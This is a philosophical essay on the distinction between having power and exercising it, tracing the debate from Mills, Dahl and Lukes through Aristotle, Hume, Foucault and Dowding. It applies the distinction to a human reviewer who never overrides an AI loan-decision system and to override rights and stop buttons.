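# Power as capacity and power as exercise, and what the difference means for human oversight that is never used

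## The dispute over how to find out who has power

Power, in political philosophy, is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes. Philosophers and political scientists disagree about how to tell who has it, and the hardest cases are people who could do something but never do. For example, a bank might use an AI system to decide loan applications and have a human reviewer who sees each decision before it takes effect and can reject it. Laws on AI are beginning to require this kind of role. Over a year, the system makes ten thousand decisions and the reviewer approves them all. She may be in control, if she read every file, found nothing wrong, and would have stopped a bad decision. Or perhaps she stopped reading the files months ago, or the bank's staff would ignore a rejection. The year's record would be the same in each case.

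The puzzle about what a record of unused oversight can show is older than AI. American political scientists and sociologists argued over a version of it in the 1950s and 1960s, when they were trying to determine who ran the United States and its cities. In *Power*, the social theorist Steven Lukes (2005) describes two connected questions in that dispute: how to think about power and study it, and whether American politics was a pluralist democracy or controlled by a ruling elite. Answering the second question required some view on the first.

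### Mills, Dahl and New Haven

In *The Power Elite*, the sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) argued that a small set of men at the top of the big corporations, the federal government and the military were in a position to make the decisions that shaped everyone else's life. He defined the powerful as "those who are able to realize their will, even if others resist it". He thought this ability depended on their positions, and wrote that the hundred most powerful Americans would be powerless without the institutions they command. He cared more that they held posts from which they could make the big decisions than whether they actually made them, and he thought their failures to decide often had greater consequences than their decisions. He also distrusted what they reported about themselves, because people in high office tend to notice resistance to their power more than the power itself.

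Three years earlier another sociologist, Floyd Hunter, had given a similar account of Atlanta, a city of half a million people that he called Regional City.

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) that people can put the claim of a ruling elite in a form that is "virtually impossible to disprove". If the visible leaders of a town turn out not to rule it, a believer can say that hidden leaders do, and if the hidden leaders turn out not to rule it either, that someone else stands behind them. Dahl wanted a test that the claim could fail. In the version that Lukes quotes, the supposed elite must be a well-defined group, and the researcher must find a fair sample of key political decisions on which its preferences differed from those of any other likely group. The elite rules if it regularly gets its way in those cases. Dahl said that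 neither Mills nor Hunter had seriously tried to examine such cases.

Dahl then did it himself, in New Haven, Connecticut. The city was a reasonable place to look for an elite, since Dahl (1961), in *Who Governs?*, reports that its fifty largest property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 of the taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of all real property. He examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' nominations for office, as the political scientist David Baldwin lists them in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book in the magazine *The New Leader*, the core of the research was trying to identify, from interviews and public records, every person who took part in such decisions between 1955 and 1959. Dahl credited direct influence to those who successfully initiated proposals or vetoed them.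 Only a few people had much of it, but they were mostly different people in each field. None of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed hinted at a secret group running the city. He concluded that New Haven had a pluralist system, with many sets of leaders, each drawing on different resources.

Critics soon answered that a researcher who looks only at decisions will miss anyone who keeps a matter from coming up for decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made that argument in 1962, and in 1974 Lukes added that people can also have power by shaping what others want. Lukes also makes a plainer objection that matters more for the reviewer. He writes that Dahl's method essentially meant "identifying power with its exercise", that is, with its actual use.

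### What Dahl's formula allows and what his method can count

Whether that is fair to Dahl depends on which part of his work one reads. He had already defined power in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He motivated the definition with two examples. In the first, a man on a street corner commands all the drivers to keep to the right, and they do, but people would think him mad if he claimed to have made them do it. In the second, a policeman in the middle of a junction orders traffic that would have gone straight ahead to turn, and it turns. The drivers do as each man says, but only the policeman changes where they go.

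Dahl turned the difference into a number. Let p1 be the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p2 the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power, with respect to that act and that response, is

M = p1 − p2.

In his example, a student called Jones has about a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so M is 0. A threat to fail Jones in the course raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. M is also 0 for the man on the corner, because the drivers keep right whatever he shouts.

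Under this definition, A needs only to be able to act, so Dahl could have had his power over Jones for a whole career without threatening a single student. But a researcher has to estimate the two probabilities from a record, which is difficult if A has never acted. In the reviewer's case, the act is a rejection and the response is that the bank stops the decision. The bank stopped none of the ten thousand decisions she approved, so p2, the chance that it stops a decision she has not rejected, is about 0. The researcher would estimate p1 from the share of her rejections that the bank honored, but she made none, so p1 cannot be estimated. Her power might be 1, if every rejection would have held, or 0, if none would have, and another ten thousand approvals would not narrow that range.

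A researcher who uses the New Haven method counts successful initiatives and vetoes, finds none by the reviewer, and records a zero. This turns what was a blank in the formula into a finding that she has no influence. The same would have happened to a New Haven family that could have blocked a redevelopment plan but liked the plan. Dahl's 1958 test is a little more careful because it uses only cases where the supposed elite wanted something that others opposed. Where there was no such conflict, the test cannot be applied, and the researcher should conclude that the claim remains untested.

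Dahl knew from his own work that records fall short of the concept. He and two colleagues had tried to rank 34 US senators by their influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. M required comparing what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill with what it did when he stayed out of it. No systematic record of such efforts existed, so the researchers took each senator's vote as a sign of what he had done beforehand. This method overrates what Dahl called the chameleon, a senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will go and votes with it. If he always guesses correctly, he ranks at the top even though he has influenced no one. The reviewer's year could produce a similar mistake. Scoring her by how often the outcome matched her vote would give her ten thousand out of ten thousand, and counting her vetoes would give her zero, but neither score measures whether a rejection would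 have worked.

Baldwin defends Dahl by arguing that the dispute was about measures of power and hardly touched the abstract concept. He points out that Bachrach and Baratz never cited Dahl's 1957 article and criticized only one of the six working measures of influence in the New Haven book. The sociologist G. William Domhoff is much more critical of Dahl. In *Who Rules America?*, he traces what he calls Dahl's "single-operation definition of power" to a strand of positivism that entered political science through behaviorist psychology. Baldwin's count of six measures is evidence against the word "single". Baldwin seems right about Dahl's definition, since a definition built on "can" allows for power that nobody uses. But Lukes's charge still holds against Dahl's method, at least for the count of initiatives and vetoes, because that count gives the same result for a person who could not have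 acted and a person who could have but didn't.

Mills is open to a different complaint. His definition also leaves room for unused power, but he inferred power from the post a person held, without testing the inference against a set of cases that could have shown him wrong. Pluralists accused writers like him of confusing potential power with actual power. *Democracy's Power Structure* gives the example of a rich man who spends his money on collecting paintings, so that his wealth has no effect on city hall. Dahl called such resources the "base" of power and described the base as inert until someone exploits it. But it doesn't follow that the collector is powerless. His purchases don't show whether he could have swayed the city council had he wanted to, and neither does his wealth alone.

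### Dispositions, counterfactuals, and power to and power over

The terms "outcome" and "disposition" help describe what someone could have done, though the New Haven dispute mostly left them in the background. An outcome is any state of affairs that an action can bring about or prevent, such as a loan refused or a bill passed. A disposition is a fact about what a thing would do under given conditions. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, even if it sits in a cupboard for fifty years without a chip. The philosopher Torsten Menge (2018), in *The role of power in social explanation*, treats power as a disposition, something a person can have without exercising it.

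A disposition also depends on some underlying fact, which Menge calls its causal base. For the glass this is its physical structure. For power over other people it is often the behavior of third parties. Menge's example is a boss who can fire an employee only because the personnel department will then stop the pay, security will bar the door and the IT staff will close the account. If they all do so because they are fond of her, she has the power, but only for as long as they remain fond of her. If her employees regularly do as she tells them for reasons of their own, she is closer to the man on the street corner, because their regular compliance doesn't prove that she could get them to do anything else.

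Claims about dispositions imply counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if the reviewer had rejected a certain loan decision in March, the bank would have stopped it. No log records this, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as how the bank's software handles a rejection or what the staff did when a different reviewer rejected something. Claims about used powers also involve counterfactuals. Dahl's formula includes one, since what B "would not otherwise do" is a claim about something that did not happen. When A acts, the unknown is what B would have done without A, but when A never acts, it is how B would have responded, and a study of past decisions has no cases of that response.

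The word "power" can mean *power to*, the ability to bring about an outcome, or *power over*, the ability to affect what other people do or what happens to them. Someone who can read German has a power to do something but may have no power over anybody. Dahl confined his formula to relations among people, so it defines power over. In practice the two often depend on each other. The reviewer's power to stop a loan decision rests partly on power over the colleagues who would have to carry out the rejection, and it gives her some power over the applicants too. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes contrast power in general, a capacity to bring about effects, with the narrower subject of Lukes's own book, power over others that dominates them.

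Peter Morriss, a political theorist who has taught at the University of Galway in Ireland, works with the general sense. He came to the subject through the same dispute. Lukes lists a 1972 article by Morriss among the works that doubted whether the pluralists had described American democracy accurately. But Morriss has also disagreed with critics of Dahl. In *Steven Lukes on the concept of power*, Morriss (2006) argues that Lukes's concept is flawed, and that Lukes could save his argument by recognizing that he is not using a concept of power at all.

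Morriss's main work, *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, came out in 1987 and again in 2002 with a new introduction. It asks why anybody needs a concept of power, a question the New Haven disputants had mostly skipped. As Hayward and Lukes report his answer, people planning something need to know what they and others are able to do. In an example they take from the political philosopher Brian Barry, the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. People assigning blame need to know who could have made a difference to what happened. People judging a society need to know how far its citizens can meet their own needs and how far they are free from the power of others. A list of past victories is a poor guide for the first purpose, since an official who has never done anyone a favor may be the one worth bribing. Morriss holds that power is an ability, which a person can have without ever using it, and he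 calls the mistake of equating power with its use the exercise fallacy.

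## The argument that power is an ability and not its use

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle defended the idea that someone can have a power without using it. His opponents in *Metaphysics* were the Megarians, Greek philosophers who held that a thing can act only while it is acting. On their view, a man who is not building cannot build. *The Megaric Possibility Paradox* notes that the Megarians may not have been an organized school, and that the Greek verb in Aristotle's report can mean either "can" or "to be possible". Their thesis may therefore have been about what agents are able to do, or about what is possible in general. Aristotle's replies are mostly about abilities.

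### From the Megarians to Kenny

Aristotle argued that to be a builder is to be able to build. People acquire this art by learning it and lose it through forgetting, accident or the passage of time. If the Megarians were right, a builder would lose the art every time he stopped work, even though none of these things had happened to him. The Megarians would also have to explain how he could start again at once without relearning it.

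Aristotle drew other absurd conclusions from the thesis. A person with good eyes who isn't seeing anything would be blind, so people would go blind many times a day. Someone sitting would be unable to get up, because he isn't getting up, so he would have to sit forever. Aristotle concluded that a thing can be capable of walking and yet not walk. His own test was that something is capable of doing a thing if there is nothing impossible in its actually doing it.

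These powers go unused only for a while. The builder has built houses before and will probably build more. A power that its owner never uses is a harder case, and it isn't clear that Aristotle would have allowed it. In *Aristotle's Theory of Powers*, Shaikh (2019) attributes to him the claim that every possibility is eventually realized, which might rule out such a power, depending on which possibilities Aristotle meant. But the argument about the builder seems to apply even to a power that is never used. If a man finished his training, inherited a fortune the next day and never built a house, the inheritance would not have made him forget how to build.

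David Hume took nearly the opposite view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He called the distinction between a power and its exercise "entirely frivolous", and wrote that nobody has an ability unless they use it. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, traces this to Hume's account of causation. Hume thought people get the idea of power only from seeing one kind of event regularly follow another, together with the mind's habit of passing from one to the other, which leaves no room for an unused power in the thing itself.

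Hume needed the distinction again when he turned to the emotions, because people are proud of money they have not spent and afraid of others who have not harmed them. He imagined a man who meets an armed enemy in the street but knows that the enemy is too afraid of arrest to attack. The man does not think he is in the enemy's power, since fear of the magistrate restrains the enemy as well as chains would. If someone could reward or punish the man at will, with nothing to hold them back, he would consider himself completely in that person's power. Hume could find no difference between these cases except in what experience leads the man to expect. He concluded that the power people attribute to someone is the possibility or probability that the person will act.

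So Hume allows that a person can have a power before using it, but only as a likelihood that he will use it. According to Mattey, it follows that if the unrestrained person does no harm, then philosophically speaking he never had the power to do it. Hume's probability also differs from those in Dahl's formula, because Dahl asked how likely B is to respond if A acts, and Hume asked how likely A is to act. Suppose the armed enemy would certainly get the man's wallet if he drew his weapon, but will certainly not draw it. He has a great deal of power by Dahl's measure and none by Hume's.

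Hume found misers harder to explain. A miser enjoys the power his money gives him to buy pleasures, though he never buys any and has no reason from experience to expect that he will. Hume attributed this enjoyment to a false feeling that the will can move in any direction. It seems simpler to say that the miser enjoys a real power, since shops would take his money if he offered it. The blog post *Hume's Uses of the Power/Exercise Distinction* (2016) argues more generally that an adequate account of human passions seems to require something like the distinction Hume had rejected.

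In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny described Hume's position as a form of reductionism. As Lukes reports, Kenny thought people who overlook the nature of powers try to reduce them either to their exercise, as Hume did, or to their vehicle, the thing that gives the power. Descartes reduced powers to their vehicle when he identified the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. Political theorists now call these mistakes the exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy.

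Kenny also discussed what he called two-way powers, which people can use or not as they choose. Not every human power is two-way, since someone who hears a language she knows can't decide not to understand it. But most powers that matter in politics are, and this affects what non-use can show. As Shaikh reads Aristotle, a power necessarily operates once the conditions that trigger it are in place. If dry wood sits in a hot fire and doesn't burn, there is good reason to doubt that the fire can burn it. But a person may have everything she needs to do something and not want to do it, so her inaction is much weaker evidence that she can't.

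### Morriss's argument

Morriss's case for treating political power in the same way comes down to a short argument:

1. To say that someone has a power is to say what they can do.
2. People can be able to do things that they never do.
3. So people can have powers that they never use, and a record of use is evidence of a power, not the power itself.

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that the word "power" means an ability and not its use. Dahl's definition contains the word "can", and Lukes calls power a dispositional concept. Lukes says that most people would call a judge who can impose a death sentence more powerful than one who can't. They could say so without checking whether the first judge had ever imposed one.

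An opponent could deny that people are able to do things they never do. This is the Megarian position again, applied to a lifetime instead of a moment, and it has similar problems. It implies that if the judge retires without having passed a death sentence, she was never able to pass one, while a colleague who held the same office under the same law and passed a single death sentence in his last week on the bench was able to.

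The opponent could also keep the word "power" for the influence people actually have on events and use another word for what they could do. This is logically consistent, since anyone may define a word as they like, so Morriss has to base his answer on what people want the concept for.

A record of use normally shows that a person was able to do the thing then, but it may not show a lasting ability. A beginner who hits the bull's-eye with one dart probably can't do it again. A record without any use shows even less, unless the person tried and failed. Lukes accepts that using power can be evidence of having it. He adds that until someone has successfully used a power, any judgment that they have it is fallible, because it depends on guesses about circumstances that have not arisen.

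The argument also goes further than Bachrach and Baratz's criticism of the pluralists. They complained that Dahl could identify power only when someone visibly exercised it, and Parietti's *On the Concept of Power* (2015) describes this complaint as what later writers called the exercise fallacy. But keeping a matter off the agenda is still an action, even when people do it quietly, and Bachrach and Baratz insisted in their later book that such "nondecisions" are themselves observable decisions. A researcher could find every hidden use of power in a city and still miss powerful people who had never had a reason to act.

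### Why an unused power has to count

Morriss argues that people talk about power in practical, moral and evaluative contexts. In practical contexts, they want to know how to get others to do things for them and how to avoid the risk of others doing unwelcome things to them. Lukes, who builds on this account, adds that they need to know an official's formal powers, what she can really do given her situation and character, and what she might do under pressure. All of this concerns acts that may not have happened yet. Someone about to open a restaurant wants to know whether the licensing officer could close it, and this knowledge is most useful before the officer has closed anything.

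Power matters morally mainly because people can excuse themselves by showing that they lacked it. Morriss points out that we praise and blame people for what they do or fail to do, not for their powers. But an alibi works by showing that the accused could not have committed the crime, and someone who failed to prevent a disaster can sometimes plead that he could not have prevented it. Suppose a good swimmer watches a child drown and does not use his ability to save her. If an unused power were no power, he could plead that he had been unable to help, and so could anyone else who failed to act.

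Lukes thinks Morriss doesn't take this far enough. He sees the powerful as the people others can hold responsible for significant outcomes, including outcomes they did nothing to bring about. His example is the shortage of decent, affordable housing in large cities. It may result from the separate choices of renters, lenders, developers and planners, none of whom intended it. Lukes counts politicians as powerful if they could do something about the shortage, even if they don't. This is a stronger claim than Morriss's, but it also depends on unused power.

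In the evaluative context, we judge whole societies. Morriss separates citizens' power to meet their own needs from their freedom from other people's power, because a person can lack power without being in anyone else's power. Past use of power is a poor measure of either. A healthy woman who has never seen a doctor is better off if she could see one tomorrow, and a tenant is in her landlord's power if he can evict her whenever he likes, even if he has never evicted anybody.

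Morriss also holds that a society deserves condemnation if its arrangements leave people with less power than they could have had, whether or not anyone intended this. Lukes objects that the two evaluative questions are harder to separate than this suggests, because corrupt officials and landlords who discriminate often keep people powerless deliberately. Whichever of them is right, someone who knew only which powers people had used could not make either writer's assessment.

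These examples show that even if "power" meant the use of an ability, people would still need a word for unused abilities to discuss most of the questions that got them interested in power. The examples don't prove that "power" must mean an ability, but it seems better to let it mean that and to call the use "exercise".

### Whether the pluralists and Lukes made the mistake

Lukes accuses Dahl and his fellow pluralist Nelson Polsby of the exercise fallacy, because they equated power with success in making decisions. Their own descriptions of power are more mixed. Dahl's 1957 article describes his intuitive idea of power both in terms of what A can get B to do and in terms of a successful attempt by A to get B to do it. As Lukes noticed, the former is about a capacity and the latter is about its exercise. Polsby plainly defined power as an ability in 1963, when he described it as "the capacity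 of one actor to do something affecting another actor" in a way that changes the likely course of events.

The pluralists' best defense is that they were making a claim about evidence. Polsby studied who wins decisions because he thought direct conflict comes closest to "an experimental test" of people's capacities to affect outcomes. A wrestling match is a good way to find out which of two people is stronger, and we can use one without believing that strength consists in winning matches. Dahl also called the frequency of a person's successful initiatives and vetoes a "rough test" of influence. He included initiatives that nobody opposed, so he did not always think that power shows up only in conflict.

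Parietti gives this defense some support, although he does not admire Dahl's definition. He argues that the conditions for detecting something must differ from its full definition, because otherwise the research would discover nothing new. Political scientists, for example, can diagnose a civil war from conditions that fall short of a definition of civil war. If Dahl and Polsby meant their tests in this way, they could use decisions to detect power without defining power as success in decisions.

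But not all pluralists kept the two apart. In 1968 Richard Merelman defended the pluralist approach and praised it because it "stressed operational definitions". An operational definition identifies a concept with the procedure for measuring it. Anyone who defines power operationally by success in decisions is therefore making a claim about what power means, and commits the exercise fallacy.

Even a pluralist who understands what "power" means can draw the wrong inference from the evidence. Wrestling matches provide no evidence about the strength of someone who never enters the ring. Dahl considered the participants with the largest share of successes to be the most influential. To conclude that they were more influential than people who took no part, he would have to assume that anyone with as much influence would have used it in the decisions he studied. He might have had grounds for that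 assumption in some cases, but he couldn't get them from a table of successes and defeats. So the defense shows that Polsby's definition and one of Dahl's avoid the fallacy, but it doesn't justify treating people who took no part as powerless.

Lukes made the same mistake in 1974, when he wrote that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. In the second edition of his book, he says that this definition commits the exercise fallacy, since power is a capacity that people may never exercise or need to exercise. He also withdraws the assumption that power always works against the interests of those subject to it. He now defines power as agents' ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering their own interests or by affecting the interests of others for better or worse.

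The old sentence could be defended in much the same way as Polsby's. It says when A *exercises* power, so it might be an account only of exercise. Lukes knew the difference between having power and exercising it in 1974, because he used it against Dahl in the same book. But he had presented the sentence as stating the underlying concept of power, and he doesn't try to defend it now. He writes that he had really defined the securing of compliance to domination. This is close to what Morriss advises, though Morriss thinks the admission undermines Lukes's argument unless Lukes also stops calling it an argument about power. They still disagree about how much of the 1974 book holds, but both now accept that power is an ability.

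### Foucault and power that exists only in action

The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault held that power exists only when someone puts it into action. *The Subject and Power* (Foucault, 1982) describes a relationship of power as "a mode of action upon actions", in which some actions shape which other actions are possible.

Morriss's reply is about translation. Foucault's word was *pouvoir*, which tends to mean the exercise of power, while *puissance* normally means the capacity. Lukes quotes Morriss as saying that only a lax translation makes people think Foucault had anything to say about *puissance*. Lukes calls this "surprisingly obtuse", because Foucault wrote at length about how people come to comply willingly with those who dominate them, and nobody can understand domination without understanding that.

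Foucault and Morriss could both be right. We can learn a great deal about the use of power by studying how teachers, doctors and prison officers shape other people's conduct, but it doesn't follow that these professionals have no power when they go home. If Foucault is only saying that he studies the exercise of power, Morriss has no reason to object. If Foucault is saying that people can affect others' actions only while they are doing so, his claim faces the same objection as the Megarians' thesis.

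Foucault himself seems to rely on the distinction. He writes that life in any society makes it possible for people to act on one another's actions, and then adds that this is actually happening. He would have no reason to add this if the two were the same. In *Discipline and Punish*, his 1975 book on prisons, he discusses the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates are always visible and have to behave as if a guard were watching. In a passage from the book that Lukes quotes, he writes that "the perfection of power should tend to render its actual exercise unnecessary". On its face, this describes power that nobody is exercising.

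A follower of Foucault could answer that the Panopticon is an example of power in action even when the guards' tower is empty, because the building keeps the inmates visible all day. This answer requires giving up the idea that power belongs to particular agents, which Foucault was willing to do. The sociologist David Garland, whose summary Lukes endorses, says that power in Foucault's sense is not the property of particular individuals or classes.

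This disagreement is more serious than the one about French vocabulary. Foucault wanted to know how certain arrangements and techniques produce obedience, and for that purpose it may not matter much who holds the power. But who holds it matters a great deal to someone deciding whom to bribe or blame. Foucault's concept can't replace Morriss's for those purposes, though Morriss's is no substitute for a study of prisons.

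### Relations, stable capacities and circular definitions

Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that "power to" refers to social relations, as "power over" does, so the two are aspects of a single concept of social power. She is objecting to the contrast theorists commonly draw, in which power over is a relation between people and power to is a disposition of the person who has it. Morriss answered that her emphasis on how much people depend on one another is an important point about the world, but does not affect the concept of power as an ability. Pansardi has maintained that the relational reading better fits how social and political theorists use the word.

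She has a good point about many political powers. A minister can't raise a tax without officials to collect it. But relations can last while nobody is acting on them, so even a thoroughly relational account of power can allow for unused power. Menge cites Jeffrey Isaac, who in 1987 described power as the capacities to act that people have because of the enduring relations in which they take part. A teacher can grade assignments because of her relation to her students, and she has that power even on a day when there is nothing to grade. Isaac's view bases the capacity on a relation without committing the exercise fallacy.

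Abizadeh (2021), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, also treats social power as a relation, but between an agent and outcomes. He denies that all social power reduces to power over other people, and thinks that those who believe it does have confused power over others with power to get something despite resistance. On his account, a group's power to build a bridge together can be social power even if the group has no one to overcome.

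Menge agrees that a person can have power without exercising it, but he doubts that the word "power" refers to any one stable capacity. A stable capacity, in his sense, tends to have its characteristic effect across many different settings, as aspirin tends to relieve headaches even when other causes interfere. He considers theories that ground power in the ability to use force, in access to resources, or in collective acceptance, and argues that none of them identifies such a capacity. If he is right, a researcher who studies a boss's power over her employees may learn little about a government's power over its citizens.

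Morriss had already partly reached this conclusion. Menge quotes his remark that people's powers are "far too varied" to generalize about. Morriss also thought that power is not a crucial term in scientific explanations of politics. Saying that opium has a power to make people sleep predicts its effect but doesn't explain what in opium causes it. Menge thinks this objection is too strong, since people sensibly explain that a glass broke because it was fragile, and social scientists can study the facts that give a person an ability. But explanation is not among Morriss's three purposes, so he can accept Menge's main conclusion without giving up any of his own argument.

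Menge's conclusion makes unused powers harder to establish. With a general theory of power, researchers could infer that someone is able to do a thing from facts that hold in many other cases. Without one, they have to examine the local arrangements that each power depends on. They also can't assume that a person who gets her way over schools could do so over housing, an inference Dahl warned against in 1958. Lukes, by contrast, thinks of power as an ability that can show itself across many issues, so on his view success in one area is at least some reason to expect it in others. Whether Dahl or Lukes is right is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ from person to person.

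Parietti's own objection is that the existing definitions of power are circular. Dahl explained power over B as what A "can" get B to do, but "can" means "has the power to", so by this definition people have power if they have the power to get what they want from others. Parietti finds the same circle in the philosopher John Searle's more careful definition from 2010, which specifies the action and requires A to bring it about intentionally. He would presumably say the same of *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, according to which agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they "can voluntarily determine whether that outcome occurs". Aristotle's test has a similar problem, because it explains what a thing is capable of by what is not impossible for it.

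Parietti traces the circularity to a shared assumption that power is like an observable object. Drawing on the work of the political theorist Hannah Arendt, he argues that power is a condition under which people may do certain things, and that it corresponds to possibility rather than necessity.

For the reason Parietti gives, Morriss's claim that power is what an agent can do couldn't teach the word "power" to someone who didn't understand "can". But the argument against the exercise fallacy requires only that "has the power to" and "can" be equivalent, and Parietti insists that they are. If they are equivalent, and a person can do something without doing it, then she can have the power to do it without using that power. Parietti's idea of power as possibility supports the same conclusion, since something can be possible and never happen.

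The circularity is a bigger problem for someone who wants to find out who has power. A researcher who doesn't know whether an official can block a plan learns nothing from being told that she has the power to block it if she can. He would have to look at her resources and how the people she depends on would respond if she tried.

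## Why the means of power are not the power itself

When an official has never used her power, her resources are an obvious place to look for it, but they are easy to mistake for the power itself. This mistake is called the vehicle fallacy. The standard example is whisky, which has the power to intoxicate people because it contains alcohol. The alcohol is the vehicle. Whisky exercises its power when somebody drinks it and gets drunk, so an unopened bottle has the power and the vehicle but isn't exercising the power.

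Alcohol is a substance that a chemist can distill out of whisky, weigh and pour into another bottle, but nobody can do any of this to a power, such as whisky's power to make people drunk. People knew that beer and wine made them drunk thousands of years before anyone identified ethanol, so they knew about the power without knowing about its vehicle, the alcohol. Someone could also measure the alcohol in a bottle precisely without knowing what it does to a drinker. The effect depends on the drinker too, since a glass that makes a child ill may do little to a heavy drinker.

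### Weapons, wealth and Vietnam

The means of power in politics are usually money, social position, weapons and legal rights. Lukes thinks people are tempted to mistake these means for power itself when they suppose that power must be whatever operates when someone uses it. He says sociologists have equated power with wealth and status, and military analysts have equated it with forces and weapons. His counterexample is the United States, which found in Vietnam, and again in postwar Iraq, that military superiority is not the same as power.

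American forces could destroy almost any target they could find in Vietnam. But the American government wanted to keep South Vietnam out of communist hands, and Saigon fell in 1975, two years after the last American combat troops had left. A power is always a power to do something in particular, and the power to destroy North Vietnam is different from the power to keep an ally in office. The United States never used its nuclear weapons, so perhaps it had the power to win and chose not to use it. Nothing in the argument about unused power rules this out, but a list of bombs and aircraft doesn't settle whether they could have kept that ally in office.

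Lukes bases his general definition of power on John Locke's, in which having power means being able to make or receive a change, and adds being able to resist one. The North Vietnamese had a great deal of power to resist in the Vietnam War, although they had far fewer weapons than the Americans.

Lukes still has a use for inventories. He writes that counting resources can be a clue to who has power.

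### Dowding's reply

The political scientist Keith Dowding thinks the supposed vehicle fallacy is often not a fallacy. He set out part of his argument in a 2003 reply to Brian Barry and developed it in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), subtitled *The Fallacy of the Vehicle Fallacy*.

Dowding begins with how scientists treat dispositions. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never goes near water. Chemists explain this by the structure of sugar molecules, which lets water molecules attach to them and pull them away from one another. A chemist who knows this can predict that an untouched lump would dissolve and explain why. Dowding concludes that there is nothing wrong with studying a power by studying the properties that produce it.

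He applies the same reasoning to whisky, whose link with alcohol he calls "naturally necessary". He thinks it is no accident that whisky contains alcohol, since people developed alcoholic drinks for a purpose. In a note on the sugar example, he concedes that it may be easier to demonstrate such a thing by experiment than by theory, though not in every case in the sciences. Experiment is certainly not easier for many political powers, such as a general's ability to seize the capital, which nobody would want to test by asking him to try.

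A disposition shows itself only under certain conditions, and Dowding thinks a scientific account can include those conditions. People call an object fragile if it breaks easily at normal handling temperatures, and a scientist would define fragility relative to temperature. Dowding treats outside interference similarly. If a divine agent sometimes intervened, we could look for the conditions under which he did so (Dowding suggests wet Tuesdays), and if we found no pattern, we could assign his interventions a probability. We would treat a bank manager who occasionally reversed the loan reviewer's rejections in the same way.

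In the other half of the reply, Dowding accepts that a bare count of resources can mislead, but argues that the problem goes away if the researcher measures them relationally, in comparison with what other people have. Money is his example. A family with $300,000 can buy the only house for sale in a village if none of the other bidders can raise more than $250,000. If the other bidders each inherit $100,000, the family still has its $300,000 but can no longer be sure of getting the house. A researcher could detect this change by comparing everyone's bank balances, but not by looking at the family's alone.

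Voting shows this even more clearly. Suppose three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of a company's votes, and a motion needs 51 percent to pass. No shareholder can pass a motion alone, but any two can. The shareholder with 2 percent therefore has as much power as either of the others, despite holding far fewer votes. If one of the large shareholders then buys 2 percent from the other, he holds 51 percent and can pass any motion alone. The small shareholder still has her 2 percent, but it no longer gives her any power over the result.

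A researcher can work this out from the shareholdings and the voting rule without watching a vote. Dowding discusses an account by Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler that locates power in the "game form", the rules of a game before anyone specifies what the players want. He suggests that resources can be identified with those rules. He also concludes that strategy is part of the concept of power, because what a person can get with her resources depends on what others do with theirs.

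Even rules that look trivial can affect who has power. Dowding cites studies of state supreme courts in the United States, which found that when judges vote in order of seniority, decisions go with the first voters more often than when judges vote in reverse or random order. Each judge has one vote, so if we measured power by counting votes, the judges would appear equal in all of these courts.

Dowding wanted this result for a debate about justice. The economist Amartya Sen argues that we should judge how well off people are by their capabilities, what they are able to do and be. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed an equal distribution of resources. If resources are just money, these standards look very different, because someone who uses a wheelchair may need more money than other people to get around as easily. Dowding argues that capabilities reduce to individual power. If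 relational resources measure power, they also measure capabilities, and the two standards are fairly close. This conclusion depends partly on his using "resources" in a broader sense than Dworkin did.

### How far the reply succeeds

The argument from science seems right about evidence. If we know what produces a power and under which conditions, we can attribute that power to someone who has never used it, which is an advantage over Dahl's count of decisions. Anyone studying unused powers has to rely on vehicles to some extent, since there is no exercise to observe.

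A power may come from some property or resource, its vehicle, but it doesn't follow that the two are the same. Alcohol intoxicates people, but so does ether, so the power to intoxicate can't simply be the possession of alcohol. A property developer may be able to get a building permit by either bribing or threatening an official. If she lost her money, she would lose one vehicle but could still get the permit. A scientist also has to know what sugar does in water before she can find out which of its properties is responsible.

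Menge's doubts about a general theory of power make the argument harder to extend to politics, because whisky always contains the same intoxicating ingredient and power may have no such ingredient. Dowding could reasonably answer that he needs only some set of properties behind each particular power, not a single ingredient common to all of them.

Relational measurement is a stronger objection to the usual examples of the fallacy. Dowding could agree that the Pentagon's inventory poorly predicted the outcome in Vietnam and say that the analysts had measured the wrong thing. If they had considered the terrain, the other side's organization and the losses each side was prepared to bear, they would no longer have called the American position superior for keeping the Saigon government in office.

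But this measure now includes a lot that nobody would ordinarily call an American resource, such as the willingness of the North Vietnamese to go on fighting. An analyst who had weighed all of these things would have worked out what the United States could do, which goes well beyond counting the means of power. Analysts also risk choosing the relevant resources after the event. An analyst who adds morale to the list only because the better-armed side lost can use the list to explain the defeat, but could not have used it to predict the defeat.

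Morriss can therefore keep the distinction between a power and its vehicle, and Dowding can keep his method for inferring one from the other. They disagree less than the subtitle of Dowding's article suggests. Both could object to a researcher who inferred power from resources alone, but neither could object if the researcher also checked what other people have and how they would respond. Groups need a further check because, as Dowding has long stressed, people with ample resources between them may fail to act together.

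### The right to override an AI system

Two common means of overseeing AI are a legal right to override a system's decisions and a button that stops the system. The right works through other people, as a boss's power to fire an employee does, while the button works through wiring and software. The loan reviewer could have the right and find that the bank's staff ignored her, or have the button and find that nobody had connected it.

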